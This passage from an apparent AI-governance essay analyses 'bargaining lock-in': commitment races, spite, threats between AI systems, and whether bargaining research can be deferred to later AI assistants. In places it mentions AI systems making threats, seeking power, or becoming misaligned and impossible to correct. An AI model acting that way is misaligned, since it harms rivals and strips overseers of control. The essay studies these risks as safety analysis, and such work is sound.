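The three kinds of lock-in overlap. Spite is both a value and a bargaining disposition, and a constitution could include a rule against ever yielding to threats. An institution that guards against value drift might also preserve a bad bargaining policy by accident. Suppose its experienced systems discover that demanding 60 units leads to ruinous fights. If the original copies treat any smaller demand as a sign of corrupted values, they will overrule the experienced systems. An institution that keeps its systems away from unsettling arguments might prevent them from making the discovery at all.

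An agent can usually change its demands without changing its goals. Finnveden and colleagues describe a case in which both are fixed. If one civilisation sends out colonies that later meet, the colonies could settle any differences that have developed by following an algorithm stored since before they separated. Two institutions with separate origins would not share an algorithm like this.

### Why a short-lived policy can be enough

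Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a decisive dispute and, if none occurs, a 10 per cent chance that someone corrects a flawed bargaining policy. The chance that a dispute comes before the correction is then about 34 per cent, even though the policy would have only about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting a century if no dispute ever came.

The general lock-in arguments require far more persistence than the bargaining argument does. If a government secures its power for 10 years, then 20, then 40, and the periods keep doubling, it needs 17 of them to pass a million years. With a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17. MacAskill expects a government's hold on power to strengthen over time, which would improve those odds, but a small recurring risk still matters much more over a million years than over a single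 dispute.

Short-term correction still matters for bargaining. If the yearly chance of correction in the first example rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the chance that a dispute comes before the correction falls from about 34 to about 10 per cent. Critics who expect developers to fix faults within months therefore have a much stronger objection than those who expect values to drift over centuries.

The harm can also outlast the policy that caused it. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the future locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out drops sharply, so human extinction counts as a lock-in event. By this definition, a week-long commitment could lock in the outcome of a war. Finnveden's later definition, which *What is lock in* quotes from an interview, requires a property to be very likely to hold for a very long time. The war's outcome might still meet this definition, but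 the commitment would not.

### Rivals, good values and competition

A system with no equals can demand 60 of 100 units, or all of them, without starting a fight between powerful systems. The demand may be unjust, but the harm comes from the system's values and its power over others. The harm specific to bargaining lock-in is conflict, which requires a second party with an incompatible policy. If A always demands 60 and B always accepts 40, both policies could last forever without a war.

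MacAskill's route to lock-in among several powers complicates this comparison. If nobody can profitably attack occupied territory, each power's values can persist, and threats of conquest lose much of their force. But unoccupied territory, such as the star systems in MacAskill's example, would become more important because its first owners might hold it indefinitely. A single failed negotiation over how to divide star systems could then have permanent effects, even if both sides revised their bargaining policies the following year.

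Good values protect against bad value lock-in almost by definition, although even good values could cause harm if they were too rigid to accommodate new moral insights. The effect of good values on bargaining depends on whether each side cares about what the other wants. Suppose A and B in the 100-unit game each value the other's share half as much as their own. Committing to 60 is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other has committed is below one in twelve, compared with one in four when each cares only about its own share. If each valued the other's share as much as its own, neither would gain by committing.

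A system can have admirable aims without caring about its rival's aims in this way. For example, A might want only to cure disease and B only to restore forests. Admirable aims also give other agents something to threaten. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if agents make threats and carry some of them out, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. It adds that threats may be hard to prevent.

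Competition usually works against value and institutional lock-in, because a rival can conquer an institution, outgrow it or attract its supporters. It can also discourage rigid bargaining, since agents often lose resources when they fight. *The Selfish Machine*, which disputes the claim that natural selection will favour selfish AI, argues that people may choose systems for traits such as docility, obedience and non-aggression. But a customer could want a system that obeys its owner and bargains hard with everyone else.

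Hard bargainers might survive selection even without such customers. Suppose systems in the 100-unit game meet at random, each either commits to 60 or holds back, and developers make more copies of whichever type earns more. Committing earns more only while fewer than a quarter of the systems do it, so competition would keep about a quarter of them committed, and some meetings would still end in fights. A decisive dispute could also come before selection has had much effect.

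### Which doubts count most against each argument

Hanson's objections weaken the claim that values could last for millions of years much more than the claim that a bad bargaining policy could survive until a crisis. He expects continued competition among many powers to keep values changing. That expectation supports the premise that several AI systems will bargain over high stakes, and incompatible demands can cause trouble in such bargaining.

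MacAskill forecasts that one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than all others. If he is right, value lock-in and institutional lock-in are more plausible, because the dominant power would have fewer rivals to disrupt its plans, but bargaining lock-in is less dangerous, because that power would soon have no equal to fight.

How likely this is depends partly on how fast economies grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that once robots can build more robots and factories, industrial output could double every few years or even months, which could shift the balance of power decisively. If output doubled every six months, a country that started growing two years before an equal rival would be 16 times as large when the rival started. If output doubled every ten years, it would be only about 15 per cent larger.

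Even if one power eventually becomes dominant, the period before that could be dangerous, because a weaker side may fight while it still can. Members of a dominant alliance may also have to divide their gains, though they would probably have better ways to settle disputes than enemies do. The bargaining argument therefore fails only if one power gets far enough ahead before any decisive dispute occurs, and then stays ahead. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that this will happen should give the argument's first premise no more than a 20 per cent chance, however convincing they find the evidence that AI policies persist.

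The most useful evidence for the bargaining argument would show how many developers are likely to control comparable systems, how compatible those systems' policies are, and whether corrections arrive before serious disputes. Evidence about storing digital information for a billion years is almost irrelevant to it.

### Commitments worth keeping

Some early commitments may be worth making permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and add that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from locking in later. They also note that rivals could design AI systems to enforce a compromise. This would help rivals commit to peace, and Fearon identified the inability to do so as a cause of war.

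Two countries might agree never to threaten attacks on each other's hospitals or water supplies. If either could withdraw during a crisis, the agreement would be weakest when they needed it most. MacAskill describes how AGI could enforce such a treaty if each side could verify that all the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. This would require much better methods for interpreting AI systems' internal computations. He thinks some such treaties would benefit both sides by avoiding losses from war, though they need not last forever.

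A badly written treaty could do lasting harm. If it defined every refusal of an unfair offer as a threat, it would take away a defence against exploitation. Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent dangerous forms of lock-in could itself cause one. The two countries could reduce both risks by banning only the clearest threats and allowing changes to the treaty that both approve. Finnveden and colleagues similarly favour institutions that can be changed only through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

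A ban on attacking hospitals could be just as hard to cancel as a demand for 60 units. But if both sides adopt the ban, their commitments are compatible, while if both demand 60, they fight.

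## Whether the work can be left to later AI systems

Even if a bad bargaining policy could become permanent, that alone doesn't mean people should work on the problem now. They could wait until AI systems can do the research, provided the results arrive before the policies are locked in.

### The case for waiting

A commenter on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* asked why most of these technical problems in decision theory and bargaining "can't just be left to the AIs", which should in principle be good at solving them. Future superintelligences will have strong motives to solve these problems and will know facts about their rivals that today's researchers can only guess at, so the commenter doubted that present work would help them much.

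In another online discussion, a critic argued that a superintelligence will not need people to teach it the mathematics of bargaining, and that anyone who tries is competing with it at a task it has every incentive to do well. The critic also doubted that people could do much to influence which bargaining rule such a system would settle on after reflection.

Clifton and colleagues partly accept the argument for waiting, since they think capable, aligned AI assistants could plausibly make technical research drastically faster. How much that reduces the value of present work depends on how long the assistants have before policies lock in. Suppose three people study bargaining for five years, or 15 researcher-years, and assistants equivalent to 100 researchers later take over. If the assistants have six months, they add 50 researcher-years, and the early work raises the total by 30 per cent.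 If they have one month, they add about eight, and the early work nearly triples the total. Both figures assume that someone assigns the assistants to bargaining, though many other urgent problems will compete for their time.

### Early systems may not be superintelligent

DiGiovanni replied that some of the work can safely wait, but less than the commenter suggested. He was thinking of the first systems that might enter a commitment race, and these systems could be far less capable than a superintelligence. Commitment races are subtle, and a system could be excellent at solving problems on its own, or at helping a group reach a shared goal, without being good at handling commitment races. He thinks it complacent to assume that early systems will definitely understand them better than human specialists.

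Superintelligences will probably be advanced successors of today's language models, and may use whatever bargaining rule their training gave them without examining it. A developer who wants to leave the problem to such a system would first have to make sure it reflects on how it bargains.

These replies show that waiting is risky, but they don't show that early systems will reason badly. There are few human specialists to surpass, and an AI system could read everything they have published. It also matters whether a system becomes good at bargaining research before it gets the authority to make commitments. A developer that controls the order could have a model study the problem for a month before giving it that authority, though the developer might not wait in a close race.

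DiGiovanni also worries about mistakes that people make before any AI system can advise them. For instance, a developer might train a system to insist on fair terms and take no other precautions. He wants researchers to understand the subject well enough to warn against such choices. Even if AI systems become very good at bargaining theory, a developer that doesn't know it has a problem won't ask them about it. This is a good case for doing a small amount of early research and telling developers about it, but a weaker case for a large research programme, since a warning is useful long before the theory is complete.

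He gives two more reasons for starting early. Developers need some estimate of how often rational systems would fight to judge how cautiously to deploy even an aligned one. Making cooperative commitments credible may also take time, though he is unsure how much this matters.

### Choosing a solution is another bargaining problem

Torges doubts that later systems' greater ability would be enough, because they would have to agree on a solution as well as find one. Choosing a common standard is itself a bargaining problem, as the disagreement between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards showed, and so is agreeing on how to choose it.

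Agreement is still possible despite this regress, since people who can't agree on terms sometimes agree on an arbitrator or a coin toss. But the regress gives no reason to prefer present developers to later AI systems, because developers would face it too if they tried to choose a standard today. Torges therefore needs a second argument, that today's developers don't yet know who would gain from each choice.

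Suppose developers A and B must choose between two rules for dividing 100 units. One rule will give A's system 60 and B's 40, and the other will reverse the shares, but nobody is sure which rule favours whom. If they fail to agree, each side gets 10. The last column of the table shows how likely B must be to give way for A to gain by insisting on the first rule.

| A's estimate of the chance that the first rule favours A | A's expected share, first rule | A's expected share, second rule | A should insist if B's chance of giving way is above |
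|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | Never worthwhile |
| 60% | 52 | 48 | 90% |
| 90% | 58 | 42 | 67% |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 60% |

If A is only 50 per cent sure which rule favours it, it gains nothing by insisting on one and risks losing 40 units, so the developers only need to talk to each other and pick a rule. Holding out becomes more tempting as A becomes surer.

Torges thinks human psychology would help too. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and to care less than proportionately about very large quantities, so they may prefer avoiding a catastrophe to winning a larger share of something vast. He expects AI systems to be less prone to such biases. He also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know the best deals available start manoeuvring for the one that suits them most, while those who don't know have reason to look together for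 a deal both can accept. Negotiators who don't know the best deals may, however, settle on one that leaves large gains unused.

The case for agreeing on a rule early rests partly on developers not knowing who will gain from it, and it weakens as they learn who is ahead and what their systems will want. A clear leader may already suspect that it would do well under any rule that rewards strength. Developers who can't foresee the disputes may also agree on a rule that handles them badly. Later systems could try to recover the advantage of ignorance by working out what they would have agreed to before they knew who would gain, but a system that knows it is ahead has little reason to do so.

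Developers who wanted to agree could build compatible systems or a single joint one. Compatible systems might share rules for punishing breaches, or their developers might give the same instructions to the people who rate a system's bargaining during training. Torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world because it would remove bargaining between AI systems. But he expects developers to favour compatibility, which needs little enforcement once neither side gains by abandoning it. He knows of no case in which organisations merged to solve a coordination problem of this kind. They usually settle on a common standard, as engineers do, and existing standards bodies could host the talks.

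### Questions that no test can settle

In 2025 DiGiovanni gave another reason for not leaving everything to later systems, based on what he called "wisdom concepts". These affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but no clear objective test can show who is right about them. They include what makes a belief rational, which decision theory to follow, and how to act when unsure of one's own standards. Most of his examples concern acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by reasoning about one another, but the same concepts affect ordinary bargaining.

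Safe Pareto improvements, for instance, often require each side to bargain as it would have if the other had refused to take part. Suppose Alice can't tell from Bob's code what he would have demanded in that case. She has to infer it from other evidence, and she and Bob may disagree about how to do so. Alice could wrongly conclude that Bob has inflated his demands and reject an arrangement that would have helped them both.

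A developer can check whether an AI system's code runs or its proof is valid. If the system does well at such tasks and shows no wish to seize power, the developer may conclude that it is aligned. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether the system's initial attitudes to untestable questions would also be ones its developers would endorse after reflection. If they weren't, the system might study those questions for a long time, reach poor conclusions and shape its successors accordingly.

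The lack of a test is just as much of a problem for people working now. Philosophers have argued about decision theory for decades without settling it, and a few more years of human work are unlikely to do so. Researchers also couldn't easily show that they had improved a system's attitudes rather than just made them more like their own. A more realistic aim is early systems that treat open questions as open. In his 2023 reply, DiGiovanni suggests a minimal version: instructing aligned systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems where they may think they have to act without consulting people. He admits that this sounds obvious, but he doesn't trust developers to remember every obvious precaution. He leaves open how much of this work should come before people start relying on AI systems for the rest.

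### What current models can contribute

The Center on Long-Term Risk is already preparing to hand over some of its research to AI systems. It finds current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, but its 2026 agenda reports that they help with some conceptual tasks and that the range of such tasks might soon grow quickly. These are informal impressions from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

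The organisation expects that it will be hard to know which tasks to trust a model with when nobody can quickly check the answer, and that models will lack specialised material and tools for this subject. It is therefore building a benchmark. Its tasks are to find where a long document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", to separate important objections from ones that only look plausible, and to find and fix errors in theoretical claims when the correct results are not public. The scores should help researchers decide which tasks a model can finish alone and when it should check with a person. The organisation plans by default to keep the benchmark private, because AI companies could use it to train models in conceptual reasoning more generally, which might have dangerous uses.

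Checking AI systems' answers is likely to remain a problem even as the systems improve. When Anthropic researchers tested automated alignment research, they chose faults that already had public benchmarks, partly because an automated researcher's errors may go unnoticed on tasks that people can't supervise well. In bargaining research, a computer can easily check a formal proof that agents with certain beliefs would accept an arrangement, but it can't verify that real rivals will have those beliefs. Proving theorems can therefore be left to later AI systems more safely than deciding which assumptions to rely on.

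### How early work could backfire

Urgency also depends on whether researchers know what to do. The simplest way to stop a system from fighting is to train it to accept any offer, but Torges points out that rivals could exploit such a system, so developers would probably not build it. But if a system refuses some offers, bargaining can fail.

Making only some systems more willing to concede could even cause more fights. Suppose 30 per cent of the systems that B might meet in the 100-unit game have committed to demanding 60. B does better by not making the same commitment, so it yields to those systems and there are no fights. Researchers then persuade the developers of a third of the committed systems to drop the demand, which leaves 20 per cent committed. If B learns of this, it does better by committing to 60 itself, and then fights the 20 per cent that are still committed.

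Promoting a single fairness standard carries a similar risk. The proponent who answered the critic of bargaining research suggested training perhaps more than a third of AI systems to use one bargaining solution, so that later systems would converge on it. If a third adopted it and the rest all used a different one, 44 per cent of randomly matched pairs would have different standards. Not all of those pairs would come into conflict, but promoting the solution would have made things worse if all systems would otherwise have used the same standard. DiGiovanni is also more interested in what to do about agents that have reason to reject every fair division than in finding a more attractive fair division.

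Teaching systems to put off every commitment could also backfire, since it might delay the commitments that make safe Pareto improvements possible. This is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for narrow failures rather than try to change how they bargain in general. It also favours safe Pareto improvements because they make neither side easier to exploit, provided they leave each side's demands unchanged.

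The organisation plans to be equally cautious in its pitch to AI companies, asking only for low-effort steps that keep the option open. These requests are unlikely to do much harm, but they would leave most of the incentive to commit early in place.

### What has to come first

Clifton and colleagues advise researchers to give low priority to questions that AI assistants could answer later, and high priority to working out how to use those assistants to reduce conflict. Applied to the work discussed here, their advice suggests roughly this division:

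| Work | Can it wait for AI assistants? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding training that rewards spite or rigid commitments | No | The training may shape a system before it can help |
| Guidance for overseers on bargaining decisions | No | Overseers need it when they first rely on AI advice |
| Listing choices that would rule out safe Pareto improvements | No | Developers could make them by accident at any time |
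| Agreements between developers on compatible systems | Probably not | Agreement gets harder as each learns who would gain |
| Theory of when agents would accept safe Pareto improvements | Partly | Assistants could do proofs, but some results affect when to commit |
| How attitudes to decision theory affect bargaining | Mostly | Early systems need cautious starting attitudes, not a finished theory |

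Work on training should come first because leaving the work to aligned AI assistants assumes that developers will have them. Clifton and colleagues warn that AI systems might become misaligned and impossible to correct before they can contribute much to research on conflict. Developers could then no longer ask the system for help, but they might already have made it less dangerous by not rewarding it during training for harming rivals. Detailed bargaining advice would be much less likely to still have an effect, because a misaligned system would have no reason to follow it.
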